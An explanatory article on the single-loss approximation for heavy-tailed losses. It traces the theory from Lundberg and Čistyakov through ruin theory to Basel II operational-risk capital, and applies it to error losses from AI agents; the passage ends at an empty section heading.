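# Single-loss approximation: why the largest event dominates total losses under heavy tails

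## How a year's losses are modelled: the number of events and the size of each

The single-loss approximation is a method from insurance mathematics for estimating how much an organisation could lose in a very bad year. Calculating the combined cost of thousands of separate mishaps is difficult, so the method uses the possible size of a single mishap instead. Under certain conditions, the two calculations give nearly the same answer. The main condition is that the losses are heavy-tailed, which roughly means that a few can be thousands of times larger than the rest. Actuaries developed the theory for insurance claims, and banks adopted it in the 2000s to work out how much capital to hold against fraud, errors and system failures.

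The same problem now arises with AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) defines these as AI systems that receive high-level instructions in ordinary language, form plans and take consequential actions with little or no human oversight. A company that runs such agents may count thousands of errors a year, nearly all of them cheap, such as a duplicate refund, a misfiled invoice or a broken script that someone repairs in ten minutes. To find out whether it can estimate the chance of a ruinous year from these errors, the company needs a model of how losses from single errors add up to a yearly total.

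### Frequency and severity

Actuaries treat the number of losses and the size of each loss as two separate random quantities. A loss event is one mishap with one cause and one cost, however many people or systems it hits. A faulty update that breaks 400 customer accounts is therefore one loss event with one large cost, and not 400 small ones. The frequency, N, is the number of loss events in a year, and λ is its expected value. The severity, X, is the cost of a single event. The aggregate loss, S, is the year's total:

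S = X1 + X2 + … + XN

Modelling the number of events separately from their sizes gives more data to work with. A company with three years of records has only three yearly totals, which is far too few to estimate how likely a rare total is. If its agents make 5,000 errors a year, the same records hold 15,000 severities.

Böcker and Klüppelberg, in *Operational VaR*, a paper on bank losses, and Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, build the model on the same three assumptions:

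- Severities are independent. Knowing what one event cost does not help to predict the cost of another.
- Severities share one distribution, F. An error in December comes from the same range of possible costs, with the same chances, as an error in January.
- Severities do not depend on the count. A year with more errors does not for that reason have more expensive ones.

Each of these holds less well for AI agents. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers of foundation models, the large general models on which developers build agents, account for over 80 percent of deployments, so one defect can cause losses at many companies at once. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, model the effect on an insurer by supposing that, with probability q, a bad model update hits every customer in the same year. As the number of customers grows, the variance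 of the average loss per customer falls only to q(1 − q) times the square of the difference between a customer's expected loss in a bad-update year and in an ordinary one. If q is 1 percent and the difference is $10,000, the standard deviation of the average loss never falls below about $1,000, however many customers the insurer signs up.

For a single company, the definition of a loss event solves part of the problem, because one bad update counts as one event. The second assumption is harder to defend. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which would make December's tasks up to eight times as long as those of the previous December. The third assumption fails if a company gives its agents wider permissions during the year and they then make both more errors and more expensive ones.

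When the assumptions hold, the expected total for a year is λ times the mean severity, so 5,000 errors at an average of $20 cost $100,000. If errors arrive independently and at a steady rate, N follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and the count falls between about 4,860 and 5,140 in 19 years out of 20. The count varies too little to plausibly explain a year that costs ten times the usual amount, so such a year must result from unusually large severities.

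Shevchenko gives the variance of the total in the Poisson case as λ times the mean of the squared severity, and the squaring gives large losses much more weight. If 9,999 errors in 10,000 cost $10 each and the remaining one costs $100,000, the average is about $20. The rare error accounts for half of the expected total but 99.99 percent of the variance.

### Tail probability and the 1-in-1,000-year loss

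A tail probability is the chance that a quantity exceeds a given level x. For severity it is 1 − F(x). For the yearly total it is the chance that S is larger than x, and one can picture it by imagining the same company living through the same year 10,000 times. The losses here are invented:

| Yearly total, x | Years out of 10,000 with a larger total | Tail probability at x | Level κ of the quantile |
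|---|---|---|---|
| $96,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 50% |
| $110,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| $165,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 99% |
| $390,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| $1,500,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 99.99% |

The last column gives the same information in reverse, as the loss for a given probability. The quantile at level κ, which banks call value-at-risk, is the yearly loss that the company exceeds with probability 1 − κ. In this example it is $390,000 at the 99.9 percent level, and Böcker and Klüppelberg note that such a figure can be read heuristically as the once-in-a-thousand-year event.

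The event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening every year, including the next one, so the chance of at least one such year in a decade is about 1 percent. Ten of the 10,000 years have losses above the figure, and in one of those the loss is at least about four times as large.

The amounts in the first three rows are close together, between $96,000 and $165,000. A manager who had seen twenty ordinary years would have little reason to expect the amount in the fourth row, and no reason to expect the amount in the fifth. How quickly the amounts spread apart depends on the tail of the severity distribution.

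### Light and heavy tails

Under the bell curve, values stay close to the average. In their textbook *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, Nair, Wierman and Zwart note that a person is much more likely to have ten times the average income than to be ten times the average height. They draw the line between light and heavy tails at the exponential distribution. Its tail probability, the probability of a value greater than x, is e^(−x/m), where m is the mean. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail probability, 1 − F(x), falls more slowly than every exponential curve. This means that the ratio of 1 − F(x) to e^(−μx) is unbounded as x grows, for every positive μ.

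Two heavy-tailed distributions recur in work on losses. Under the lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a larger σ makes large losses more likely. Under the Pareto distribution the tail falls as a power of the loss:

1 − F(x) = (1 + x/θ)^−α

Here θ is the scale, in dollars, and α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Many papers use ξ = 1/α instead, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail.

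The difference between the distributions is hard to see near the average and enormous far from it. Here is the chance that a single error exceeds a given cost when the average error costs $20 in all three cases:

| Severity distribution | Above $200 | Above $2,000 | Above $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 10^43 | 1 in 10^434 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 240,000 |
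| Pareto, α = 2 | 1 in 121 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

At 5,000 errors a year, the company with exponential severities has an error above $200 every four or five years and practically never has one above $2,000. With Pareto severities, it has an error above $2,000 about every two years and one above $20,000 about every 200 years. With lognormal severities, it has an error above $20,000 about every 50 years.

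In this example the lognormal tail lies above the Pareto tail in all three columns. The Pareto tail is heavier for large enough losses, but the curves cross only at around $200,000, or 10,000 times the average error. A company whose data all fall below that point could easily mistake one distribution for the other, and its forecasts for larger losses would then be badly wrong.

No one knows which kind of tail agent losses have. Trout and colleagues warn that the loss distribution "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling extreme risks. Xu and colleagues estimate a claim probability and a severity for each monitored task, but because no histories of settled claims for agents exist yet, they had to rely on simulated portfolios, agent logs and records from other kinds of incident.

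### What the tail exponent means

Far out in a Pareto tail, a loss ten times as large is 10^α times as rare: 100 times for α = 2, about 32 times for α = 1.5, and 10 times for α = 1. The value of α also determines whether the distribution has a finite mean and a finite variance.

Whether the mean loss is finite depends on α. Losses can be sorted into bands, each ten times as expensive as the one before. If α = 1, each band is also ten times as rare, so every band adds the same amount to the mean. There is no last band, so the mean is infinite. If α = 1.5, losses become rare faster than they become expensive. Each band then adds less than the one before, and the mean is finite, at 2θ. If α = 2, the mean is θ.

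The variance depends on squared losses, so a loss ten times as large weighs 100 times as much. With α = 2, each tenfold band of losses again contributes the same amount, and the variance is infinite even though the mean is finite. With α = 1.5, each band contributes about three times as much as the one below it. Downey and Wright (1994), in *The Ratio of the Extreme to the Sum in a Random Sequence*, state the general rule that a tail with exponent α has finite moments of every order below α. A Pareto distribution therefore needs an α above 1 for a finite mean and above 2 for a finite variance. The lognormal distribution has a finite mean and variance for any σ.

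An infinite mean describes losses whose recorded average does not settle down, even though no company can lose an infinite amount. The average drifts for years, then one event raises it sharply, and a longer record only allows a larger jump.

A bell curve around the mean can approximate a year's total loss when there are many events, but only if the variance is finite, and even then it is not reliable in the far tail. In Shevchenko's example with 100 expected events and lognormal severities with σ = 2, the yearly total has a mean of 739 and a standard deviation of 546. A bell curve with these values would put the 1-in-1,000-year loss at about 2,430, whereas the correct figure is 5,853.

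### A very bad year and a typical year

When severities are heavy-tailed, the chance that a year's total exceeds a very high level is almost the same as the chance that one event alone exceeds it. This central result is a theorem that mathematicians worked out between 1964 and 1982. It holds for the subexponential distributions, a class of heavy-tailed distributions that includes the lognormal and the Pareto. Böcker and Klüppelberg write that "severe overall losses are mainly due to a single big loss". Under an exponential distribution, a very bad year consists of many events, each somewhat larger than usual.

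The theorem describes a limit, so the words "very high" matter. How far into the tail a company must go before the approximation is accurate depends on the distribution. Shevchenko found that the approximation approached the exact values for a lognormal severity with σ = 2 but was very inaccurate in a similar comparison with σ = 1.

For a company with thousands of events, the largest usually makes up less than half of the losses in a typical year, which is consistent with this result. Downey and Wright cite O'Brien's 1980 proof that, as the number of terms in a sum grows, the largest term's share of the total tends to zero with probability 1 if and only if the mean is finite. For exponents between 0 and 1, the mean is infinite and the largest event's share does not tend to zero. At α = 0.5, the total is on average twice its largest term, whether the year has a thousand events or a million.

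Downey and Wright also give a formula for how quickly the largest event's share shrinks when α is above 1. For 5,000 Pareto losses with α = 1.5, the formula's leading term gives an expected share of about 8 percent. The share is about 2.5 percent with α = 2 and about 0.2 percent with exponential severities. But if a company has only three or four events a year, one of them may well make up most of the total under any distribution.

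Both claims hold for a company whose agents make 5,000 errors a year, with Pareto severities (α = 1.5) and an average cost of $20, so that the expected total is $100,000. In a typical year the largest error costs several thousand dollars, and the smaller errors make up nearly all of the total. If the total instead reaches $1 million, the smaller errors still cost roughly $100,000, and the other $900,000 almost certainly comes from one event, because two huge events in the same year are far less likely than a single event of their combined size. An error above $100,000, large enough to outweigh all the others in an ordinary year, happens about once in 200 years.

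## 1903 to 1996: from many small claims to one large claim

Englund and Martin-Löf, in the biographical article *Lundberg, Ernest Filip Oskar*, trace the model of a random number of losses, each of random size, to the doctoral thesis that the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg defended in 1903. Lundberg used the version with a Poisson number of claims, now called a compound Poisson process. His thesis contained a central limit theorem for the total, a proof that a bell curve approximates the sum of a great many claims.

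A bell curve describes the ordinary ups and downs of an insurer's costs. In 1926 Lundberg studied the extreme ones, asking how likely an insurer is to run out of money. Few people could follow his answer because he wrote it in Swedish and in a highly individual notation. Englund and Martin-Löf report that nearly all the scholars who tried to read it gave up. Harald Cramér deciphered it and developed it into a coherent theory in monographs of 1930 and 1955.

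### How an insurer with light-tailed claims is ruined

An insurer starts with a reserve u, collects premiums at a constant rate c and pays claims as they arrive. Its reserve at time t is

R(t) = u + ct − (X1 + X2 + … + XN(t))

where N(t) is the number of claims so far. Ruin means that the reserve falls below zero, and ψ(u) is the probability that this ever happens. Premiums must bring in more than claims cost on average, or ruin is certain sooner or later. The fraction of premium income that claims use up on average is ρ.

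For the usual light-tailed claims, the probability of ruin falls exponentially as the reserve grows:

ψ(u) ≈ C e^(−γu)

Goldie and Klüppelberg's survey *Subexponential Distributions* gives the condition that determines γ. The integral of e^(γx)(1 − F(x)) over all claim sizes x must equal c/λ, where λ is the expected number of claims per unit of time.

In *Large Claims in Insurance Mathematics*, a lecture to actuaries, Teugels (1982) gave an example in which claims are exponential with a mean of 1 and use up half of the premiums. The probability of ruin with a reserve of u is exactly ψ(u) = ½e^(−u/2). A reserve of 7.9, or about eight average claims, keeps this probability at 1 percent, and a reserve of 12.4 lowers it to 0.1 percent. Each further tenfold reduction requires another 4.6 average claims in reserve.

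In such a case, ruin results from a long run of claims that are somewhat more frequent and somewhat larger than usual. According to Goldie and Klüppelberg, the claims leading up to ruin look as if they came from a different distribution, one that gives each claim size x the extra weight e^(γx). In Teugels's example, this weighting makes claims arrive twice as often and cost twice as much on average. If an insurer with a reserve of 100 is ruined, it has therefore typically paid about 100 claims averaging 2, and the largest was only about 10.

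The theory does not extend to heavy-tailed claims. For every positive γ, the weight e^(γx) grows faster than a heavy tail decays, so the integral is infinite and the condition fails.

### The definition of 1964 and its equivalent form

The tool for heavy tails came from outside insurance. Čistyakov (1964), in *Theorem on Sums of Independent Random Positive Variables*, studied branching processes, in which each particle lives for a random time and then leaves a random number of offspring (later papers spell the name Chistyakov). If the average number of offspring is below one, the population eventually dies out. Lifetimes along a line of descent add up, so the time until extinction depends on the tail of a sum.

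Čistyakov's condition concerns two independent quantities with the same distribution F, which can be lifetimes or claims. The distribution is subexponential if

P(X1 + X2 > x) / (1 − F(x)) → 2 as x → ∞

A very large total from two claims is then about twice as likely as a very large single claim. Čistyakov proved that if the condition holds for two claims, it also holds for any fixed number n, with a limit of n instead of 2. The name "subexponential" came later. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013), in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, trace it to a 1972 textbook by Athreya and Ney.

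Embrechts and Goldie (1980), in *On Closure and Factorization Properties of Subexponential and Related Distributions*, compared the sum with the largest claim instead. They called two distributions "max-sum-equivalent" if the sum of two independent claims, one from each, is about as likely to exceed a high level as the larger of the two. A distribution is subexponential if it has this relation to itself. For n claims, the condition is

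P(X1 + … + Xn > x) / P(max(X1, …, Xn) > x) → 1 as x → ∞

The proof that this is the same as Čistyakov's condition takes four steps:

1. The largest of n claims stays at or below x only if all n do. The claims are independent, so P(max > x) = 1 − F(x)^n.
2. Algebra turns the right-hand side into (1 − F(x)) × (1 + F(x) + F(x)² + … + F(x)^(n−1)).
3. As x grows, F(x) tends to 1, so each of the n terms in the second bracket tends to 1 and the bracket tends to n. Hence P(max > x) ~ n(1 − F(x)), where the sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1.
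4. Divide both P(sum > x) and P(max > x) by 1 − F(x). The second quotient tends to n by step 3. The ratio of sum to maximum therefore tends to 1 exactly when P(sum > x)/(1 − F(x)) tends to n, which is Čistyakov's condition.

The approximation in step 3 is accurate whenever n(1 − F(x)) is small. If each of 5,000 errors has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a loss greater than x, then n(1 − F(x)) is 0.0005, and the exact probability that at least one does is 0.000499875.

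Steps 1 to 3 hold for both light and heavy tails, as long as losses have no upper limit. The two differ in how the sum behaves. Claims are never negative, so the sum is at least as large as the maximum and the ratio is never below 1. Foss and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed distribution, Čistyakov's quotient comes arbitrarily close to 2 at some high levels. A heavy-tailed distribution is therefore subexponential if its tail is regular enough for the quotient to converge.

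### Two claims, with numbers

With two claims, one can calculate both probabilities exactly. For exponential claims with a mean of 1:

- P(X1 + X2 > x) = (1 + x)e^(−x)
- P(max > x) = 2e^(−x) − e^(−2x)

The ratio is close to (1 + x)/2, which grows without limit. For claims with the Pareto tail 1/(1 + x), whose tail exponent is 1:

- P(X1 + X2 > x) = 2/(x + 2) + 2 ln(1 + x)/(x + 2)²
- P(max > x) = (2x + 1)/(x + 1)²

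If either claim exceeds x, the sum does too, so 1 divided by the ratio is the chance that the larger claim exceeds x, given that the sum does.

| Level x | Exponential: ratio of sum to maximum | Exponential: chance that one claim suffices | Pareto: ratio of sum to maximum | Pareto: chance that one claim suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 18% | 1.15 | 87% |
| 100 | 50.5 | 2% | 1.04 | 96% |
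| 1,000 | 500.5 | 0.2% | 1.006 | 99.4% |

To see why the columns move in opposite directions, suppose that two claims add up to exactly 100. With exponential claims, the probability density of a split into y and 100 − y is e^(−y) × e^(−(100−y)) = e^(−100), whatever y is, so a split into 50 and 50 is as likely as one into 1 and 99. A larger total can be split in more ways, and in nearly all splits that barely reach the level, neither claim reaches it alone.

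With the Pareto tail, the density of the same split is 1/((1 + y)²(101 − y)²). The density is about 1/6,800,000 for a split of 50 and 50 and 1/40,000 for a split of 1 and 99, so the lopsided split is about 170 times as likely.

Foss and colleagues make the same comparison for the Weibull distribution, whose tail is e^(−x^τ). If the shape τ is below 1, the tail is heavy, and one of the two claims makes up nearly all of a large total. If τ is 1, the distribution is exponential, and every split of that total is equally likely. If τ is above 1, the two claims are nearly equal.

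Goldie and Klüppelberg prove the general result for Pareto-type tails by considering whether both claims exceed x/2. With tail exponent α, the probability that both do is proportional to x^(−2α), which is negligible compared with 1 − F(x), a quantity of order x^(−α). Otherwise, one claim has some moderate size y and the other must exceed x − y. When x is very large, exceeding x − y is hardly more likely than exceeding x. Either claim can be the large one, so the probability that their sum exceeds x is about 2(1 − F(x)).

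The argument fails for exponential claims, because a claim is e^y times as likely to exceed x − y as to exceed x, however large x is. If one claim is 3, the other is therefore about 20 times as likely to bring the total above x as it would be on its own. Under a heavy tail, a claim of 3 barely changes the chance that the total exceeds a million.

### Which distributions qualify

Nearly every heavy-tailed distribution that actuaries use is subexponential. The list in Goldie and Klüppelberg includes:

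- the Pareto distribution and its relatives, such as the Burr and log-gamma distributions, whose tails fall roughly as a power of the loss
- the lognormal distribution, for any σ above zero
- the Weibull distribution with a shape below 1
- the two Benktander distributions
- a distribution that the survey calls "almost" exponential, with the tail e^(−x/(ln x)^β) for a positive β

A distribution can qualify even if its mean is infinite or its variance is finite. The exponential and normal distributions do not qualify, nor does the Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 1 or more.

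Some heavy-tailed distributions fail the test, but Foss and colleagues call them "distinctly pathological". Embrechts and Goldie built one whose tail alternates between downward slopes and longer and longer flat stretches. Real loss data would give little reason to choose such a shape.

A more practical exception is a distribution with a maximum. If a reinsurer pays the part of every claim above a limit M, the insurer's share of any claim cannot exceed M. Teugels pointed out that these truncated claims have no tail, so the exponential estimates apply again. For a company that runs AI agents, a hard cap on the cost of one event would have the same effect, but only if the cap covers every kind of cost.

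Multiplying light-tailed quantities can also produce a heavy tail. Foss and colleagues show that the product of two independent exponential quantities is heavy-tailed. The product exceeds x whenever both factors exceed the square root of x, which has probability e^(−2√x), and this falls more slowly than any exponential. The cost of a faulty update might be such a product, with the number of accounts affected multiplied by the cost per account.

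Whether a distribution is subexponential depends only on its tail. *The Class of Subexponential Distributions* (Teugels, 1975) helped to establish that if the ratio of two distributions' tails approaches a positive constant, either both distributions are subexponential or neither is. For example, rearranging the probabilities of losses below $100,000 doesn't affect whether a distribution is subexponential.

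Goldie and Klüppelberg add a rule for combining different kinds of loss. Suppose a company has a subexponential loss from one source and an independent, lighter-tailed loss from another. When x is very large, the total loss exceeds x with practically the same probability as the subexponential loss alone. If one source has a tail exponent of 1.5 and the other 2.5, the combined loss has an exponent of 1.5. The lighter-tailed source may cause most of the company's mishaps and most of its usual costs, but it doesn't affect the tail in the limit.

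### A random number of claims

So far the number of claims has been fixed. For a random number N with mean λ, the theorem becomes

P(S > x) ~ λ(1 − F(x)) as x → ∞

The first part of the derivation is short. One considers each possible number of events separately and adds up the results:

P(S > x) = P(N = 1) P(X1 > x) + P(N = 2) P(X1 + X2 > x) + P(N = 3) P(X1 + X2 + X3 > x) + …

The nth term divided by 1 − F(x) tends to n × P(N = n). These limits sum to λ, the mean of N.

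The sum has infinitely many terms. Each term approaches its limit as x grows, but terms with larger n do so much later. At any given x, some terms are still far from their limits, and their combined error might not shrink to zero as x grows.

Kesten's bound rules this out. For every positive ε there is a constant K such that, for all n and all x,

P(X1 + … + Xn > x) ≤ K(1 + ε)^n (1 − F(x))

Foss and colleagues prove it by adding one claim at a time. Let A_n be the largest value of P(X1 + … + Xn > x)/(1 − F(x)) for x above some high level x0. There are two ways for n claims to exceed x:

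- The last claim comes within x0 of x, or exceeds it. Because the tail is so flat, this adds at most a constant L to the quotient.
- The last claim is smaller, and the other n − 1 claims must supply the rest. If x0 is high enough, this adds at most (1 + ε/2) times A_(n−1).

Hence A_n is at most (1 + ε/2)A_(n−1) + L, and repeating the step n times gives growth slower than (1 + ε)^n.

With this ceiling on every term, the limit of the sum equals the sum of the limits if the ceilings have a finite total. The condition on N is therefore that the expected value of (1 + ε)^N is finite for some positive ε, which means that the number of events is light-tailed. A Poisson number always satisfies this condition, because the expected value is e^(λε). For 5,000 expected errors and ε = 0.01, this is e^50, which is enormous but finite. So the proof establishes the limit but gives no useful estimate of how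 large x must be, and later researchers had to find that out by numerical tests.

For Pareto severities, the theorem holds under the weaker condition that the expected value of N^(1+α) is finite. Foss and colleagues derive this from the fact that if n claims add up to more than x, at least one of them exceeds x/n.

Some limit on the number of events is necessary, however. Suppose that the number of events, N, has a Pareto tail with exponent 1.2 and severities have one with exponent 3. The expected number of events is finite, but an extreme total is far more likely to come from an extreme number of ordinary events than from one extreme event. The definition of a loss event removes one way this could happen with AI agents. If an agent gets stuck in a loop and makes the same mistaken payment 50,000 times, the payments count as one event because they have one cause. The loop makes the severity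 tail heavier and leaves the number of events almost unchanged.

In 1975 Teugels adapted a result by Greenwood on sums with a random number of terms. Goldie and Klüppelberg credit that paper with recognising how important the subexponential class was for insurance, and they attribute the full random-sum theorem to Embrechts, Goldie and Veraverbeke in 1979, Embrechts and Goldie in 1982 and Cline in 1987. The theorem includes a converse. If N is Poisson with mean λ and P(S > x)/(1 − F(x)) tends to λ, then the severity distribution must be subexponential.

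The approximation's accuracy depends strongly on the level x. For the company from the previous section, with 5,000 expected errors a year and α = 1.5, λ(1 − F(x)) gives a probability of 1 in 200,000 that the annual total exceeds $10 million, which is within about 2 percent of the correct value. For $100,000, which is the expected total, the formula gives 1 in 200, but the correct probability is about 1 in 3.

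Another version of the theorem lets the number of claims grow with the level. Goldie and Klüppelberg report results by Heyde and A. V. Nagaev from the late 1960s on how far a total exceeds its expected value. For Pareto-type tails with a finite mean, the probability that the total of n claims exceeds its expected value by more than x is close to n(1 − F(x)), as long as n is large and x is at least some fixed multiple of n. The company therefore has about a 1 in 200 chance of a year that costs $100,000 more than expected, or $200,000 in all. The mean correction in later formulas for bank capital also accounts for the expected total.

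### How an insurer with heavy-tailed claims is ruined

The theorem for random sums also solved the problem that Cramér's method could not. The link is a formula named after Pollaczek and Khinchin. An insurer's reserve reaches its lowest point through a series of record lows, each of them below all earlier values. After each record low, the probability that another will follow is ρ. The drops from one record to the next are independent and share one distribution, so the total drop is a sum with a random number of terms, and that number has a mean of ρ/(1 − ρ). Ruin occurs if the total drop exceeds u, and the theorem gives

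ψ(u) ~ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 − F_I(u))

Here 1 − F_I(u) is the area under the severity tail beyond u, divided by the mean claim. For a Pareto-type severity with exponent α, it falls with exponent α − 1. This tail is heavier than that of a single year's losses because ψ(u) includes the chance of a ruinous claim at any future time.

Von Bahr published this result for Pareto-type claims in 1975, and Embrechts and Veraverbeke established it for the general case in *Estimates for the probability of ruin* (1982). Teugels used it in the same lecture to compare heavy with light tails. In the second example, claims have the tail 1/(1 + x²), so α is 2, and they again use up half of the premiums. To keep the probability of ruin at 1 percent, the insurer now needs a reserve of 69.4 instead of 7.9.

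Part of the difference arises because the average claim is 1.57 in the second example and 1 in the first. Measured in average claims, the reserves are about 44 in the Pareto-type example and 8 in the exponential one. The gap becomes much wider if the probability of ruin is lowered to 0.1 percent. The insurer with Pareto-type claims then needs a reserve of about 645, more than nine times as much as before, while the insurer with exponential claims needs 12.4.

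The formula gives the probability of ruin but doesn't describe how ruin happens. Mathematicians had long suspected that a single claim was responsible, and Asmussen and Klüppelberg (1996), in *Large deviations results for subexponential tails, with applications to insurance risk*, "confirm the folklore". They studied insurers with large reserves and looked only at the cases that end in ruin. In these cases, the reserve behaves like any other insurer's, growing at its usual rate, until one enormous claim wipes it out.

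The shortfall at ruin also differs. With exponential claims of mean 1, it averages 1, whatever the initial reserve. With Pareto-type claims, it grows in proportion to the reserve, because a claim that exceeds a large reserve is likely to exceed it by a lot. The limit theorem in Goldie and Klüppelberg implies that, for α = 2 and a large reserve u, the shortfall is greater than u in half of all ruins.

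For a yearly total, the one-jump result follows from the ratio of sum to maximum. Given that the total exceeds x, the chance that the largest event alone does too is P(max > x)/P(S > x), which tends to 1 as x grows. For the company with 5,000 errors, the largest error alone exceeds $1 million in about 85 percent of the years when the total does. In most of the other such years, the largest error falls just short of $1 million. A year with one very large error is still rare, occurring about once in 5,400 years.

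### The largest claim in an ordinary year

In ordinary years the number of events matters more than the shape of the far tail. O'Brien proved that the largest claim's share of the total tends to zero as the number of claims grows if and only if the mean claim size is finite.

The finite-mean case follows from the law of large numbers, by which the total of n claims grows in proportion to n. For the largest claim to keep at least a 1 percent share forever, new claims larger than 1 percent of the expected total at the time would have to keep arriving. But the expected number of such claims, over an endless sequence, is at most 100, so they eventually stop. The total keeps growing, and the largest claim's share eventually falls below 1 percent. The same reasoning works for any other percentage.

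The tail exponent α determines how quickly Pareto claims shrink when ranked from largest to smallest. The kth largest claim is typically about k^(−1/α) times the largest. For α = 0.5, the second claim is about a quarter of the largest, the third a ninth and the fourth a sixteenth. These fractions shrink so quickly that the total is on average about twice the largest claim, even when there are many claims.

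For α = 1.5, the corresponding fractions are 0.63, 0.48 and 0.40. They shrink so slowly that their sum has no upper limit, so with enough claims the largest becomes a small part of the total. Its share is proportional to n^(−1/3), which means it halves when the number of claims grows eightfold.

The share of the largest event and the probability of a very large loss therefore respond differently when a company grows. The table takes the company with α = 1.5 and an average error of $20, and changes only the number of errors:

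| Expected errors per year | Expected yearly total | Average share of the largest error | Chance per year of an error above $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $100,000 | 8% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 50,000 | $1 million | 3.6% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 500,000 | $10 million | 1.7% | 1 in 2,000 |

Each time the number of errors grows tenfold, the largest error's share of the total cost falls by more than half, and the company's yearly costs look steadier. But the chance of a $10 million error also grows tenfold. A manager who judged the risk by how steady the yearly costs looked would wrongly conclude that it was falling.

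## 2001 to 2005: banks turn the theorem into a formula

The theorem on random sums was almost twenty years old when new banking rules created a practical use for it. In January 2001, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, proposed the rules later called Basel II. Banks already held capital to absorb losses from bad loans and falling markets, and Basel II required them to also hold it for losses from errors, fraud and system failures.

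### What the Basel Committee required

Regulators call this category operational risk. It covers losses from failures of a bank's processes, people or systems, and from outside events, as Peters, Targino and Shevchenko explain in *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations* (2013). It includes legal penalties but not losses from bad strategy or damage to the bank's reputation.

A bank could calculate the capital with one of two simple methods based on its gross income, or it could build its own model. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) lists the conditions for using a model:

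- The estimate had to meet a standard comparable to the 99.9 percent quantile of losses over one year.
- The bank had to show that the model captured potentially severe losses in the tail.
- The bank needed at least five years of its own loss records, or three when it first adopted the method. It could leave out losses below a threshold such as €10,000.
- It also had to use loss data from outside the bank and experts' assessments of plausible severe losses.

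The Committee did not prescribe a severity distribution. It conceded that estimates based mainly on loss records could be unreliable where losses were heavy-tailed and few, and that expert assessments could carry more weight in such cases.

Five years of records are far too few to estimate a 1-in-1,000-year loss directly, and Mignola objected in *Uphill struggle* that no bank could meet the standard. In 2017 the Committee decided to replace the internal models with a single standard method, which has applied in the European Union since January 2025.

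### Barings and Société Générale

Two rogue traders show why the Committee cared about the tail. Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of the Singapore futures business at Barings, a British merchant bank, in 1992, and almost immediately began hiding losses from unauthorised trades. According to Hansard (1995), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. The losses had reached £827 million when the bank collapsed on 26 February 1995.

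Jérôme Kerviel's trading desk in Paris had a risk limit of €125 million. According to *Mission Green* (2008), the report of Société Générale's internal investigation, he built up a position of €49 billion in stock index futures between 2 and 18 January 2008. The bank discovered the position on 20 January, sold it over the next three days and lost €6.4 billion. Kerviel's hidden trades had made a profit of €1.5 billion in 2007, so the net loss was €4.9 billion. The bank announced an emergency sale of €5.5 billion in new shares, according to the news report *Rogue Trader costs Soc Gen €4.9 billion*.

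Kerviel concealed the positions with fictitious trades, including 947 of one kind. The fraud counts as one loss event because all of these trades had the same cause. It was in profit three weeks before the bank found it, so a record of past losses could not have shown it.

The average bank in the Basel Committee's survey of losses in 2001 reported about 530 losses above €10,000. At a hypothetical average of €100,000 each, these would total €53 million a year, and the Société Générale loss would equal 92 years of such losses. But people remember these two frauds because they were so large, so they can't show how often such losses happen. Estimating that requires records from many banks, including those without such losses.

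### 47,000 losses from 89 banks

In 2002, the Committee collected such records from 89 banks in 19 countries, which reported 47,269 losses above €10,000 from 2001 (de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan, 2007, *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*). Moscadelli analysed these data in *The modelling of operational risk*, a Bank of Italy working paper of July 2004. He pooled the banks' losses and divided them into eight business lines, including retail banking, asset management, and trading and sales.

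Moscadelli first tried the distributions that actuaries usually fit to all losses at once. He compared them with a method called peaks over threshold, which uses only the largest losses:

1. Choose a high threshold u and discard every loss below it.
2. Subtract u from each remaining loss to get the excess, y.
3. Fit the excesses with a generalised Pareto distribution, whose tail probability is (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ). For positive ξ, this is the Pareto distribution from the first section, with α = 1/ξ and θ = β/ξ.
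4. Combine the fitted tail with the number of losses per year that exceed u.

A theorem from the 1970s, cited in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024), justifies the choice of distribution in step 3. As the threshold rises, the only possible limit for the distribution of excesses over it is a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the shape of the original distribution below the threshold.

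Moscadelli found that this method described the largest losses well and that the tails were extremely heavy. Böcker and Klüppelberg summarise his estimates of α as roughly 0.7 to 1.7, which means that every business line has an infinite variance and some have an infinite mean. Chen and Wang give a narrower range of 0.7 to 1.2, with α below 1 in six of the eight lines. The difference from 1 was statistically significant in only two of those six, so the mean could be finite in the other four.

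These estimates depend on far fewer than 47,000 losses. For a related method, Chen and Wang mention a rule of thumb that uses the largest 1 to 5 percent of the data. An average business line has about 5,900 losses, so the rule would use roughly 60 to 300 of them.

De Fontnouvelle and colleagues doubted that the tails were as heavy as they looked. Pooling the data combines banks with different businesses and controls, so they studied six banks separately. They first plotted the logarithm of the tail probability against the logarithm of the loss. A Pareto tail gives a straight line with slope −α, and many of the plots were nearly straight, with slopes that often suggested an α of 1 or less.

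But the usual methods make tails look too heavy in small samples. After correcting for this, the researchers obtained estimates they considered more plausible. They estimated that the median bank needed operational risk capital equal to 5 to 9 percent of its existing minimum requirement. They could not formally rule out a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean. Because they had only one year of data from each bank, they called their results preliminary.

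### The formula of 2005

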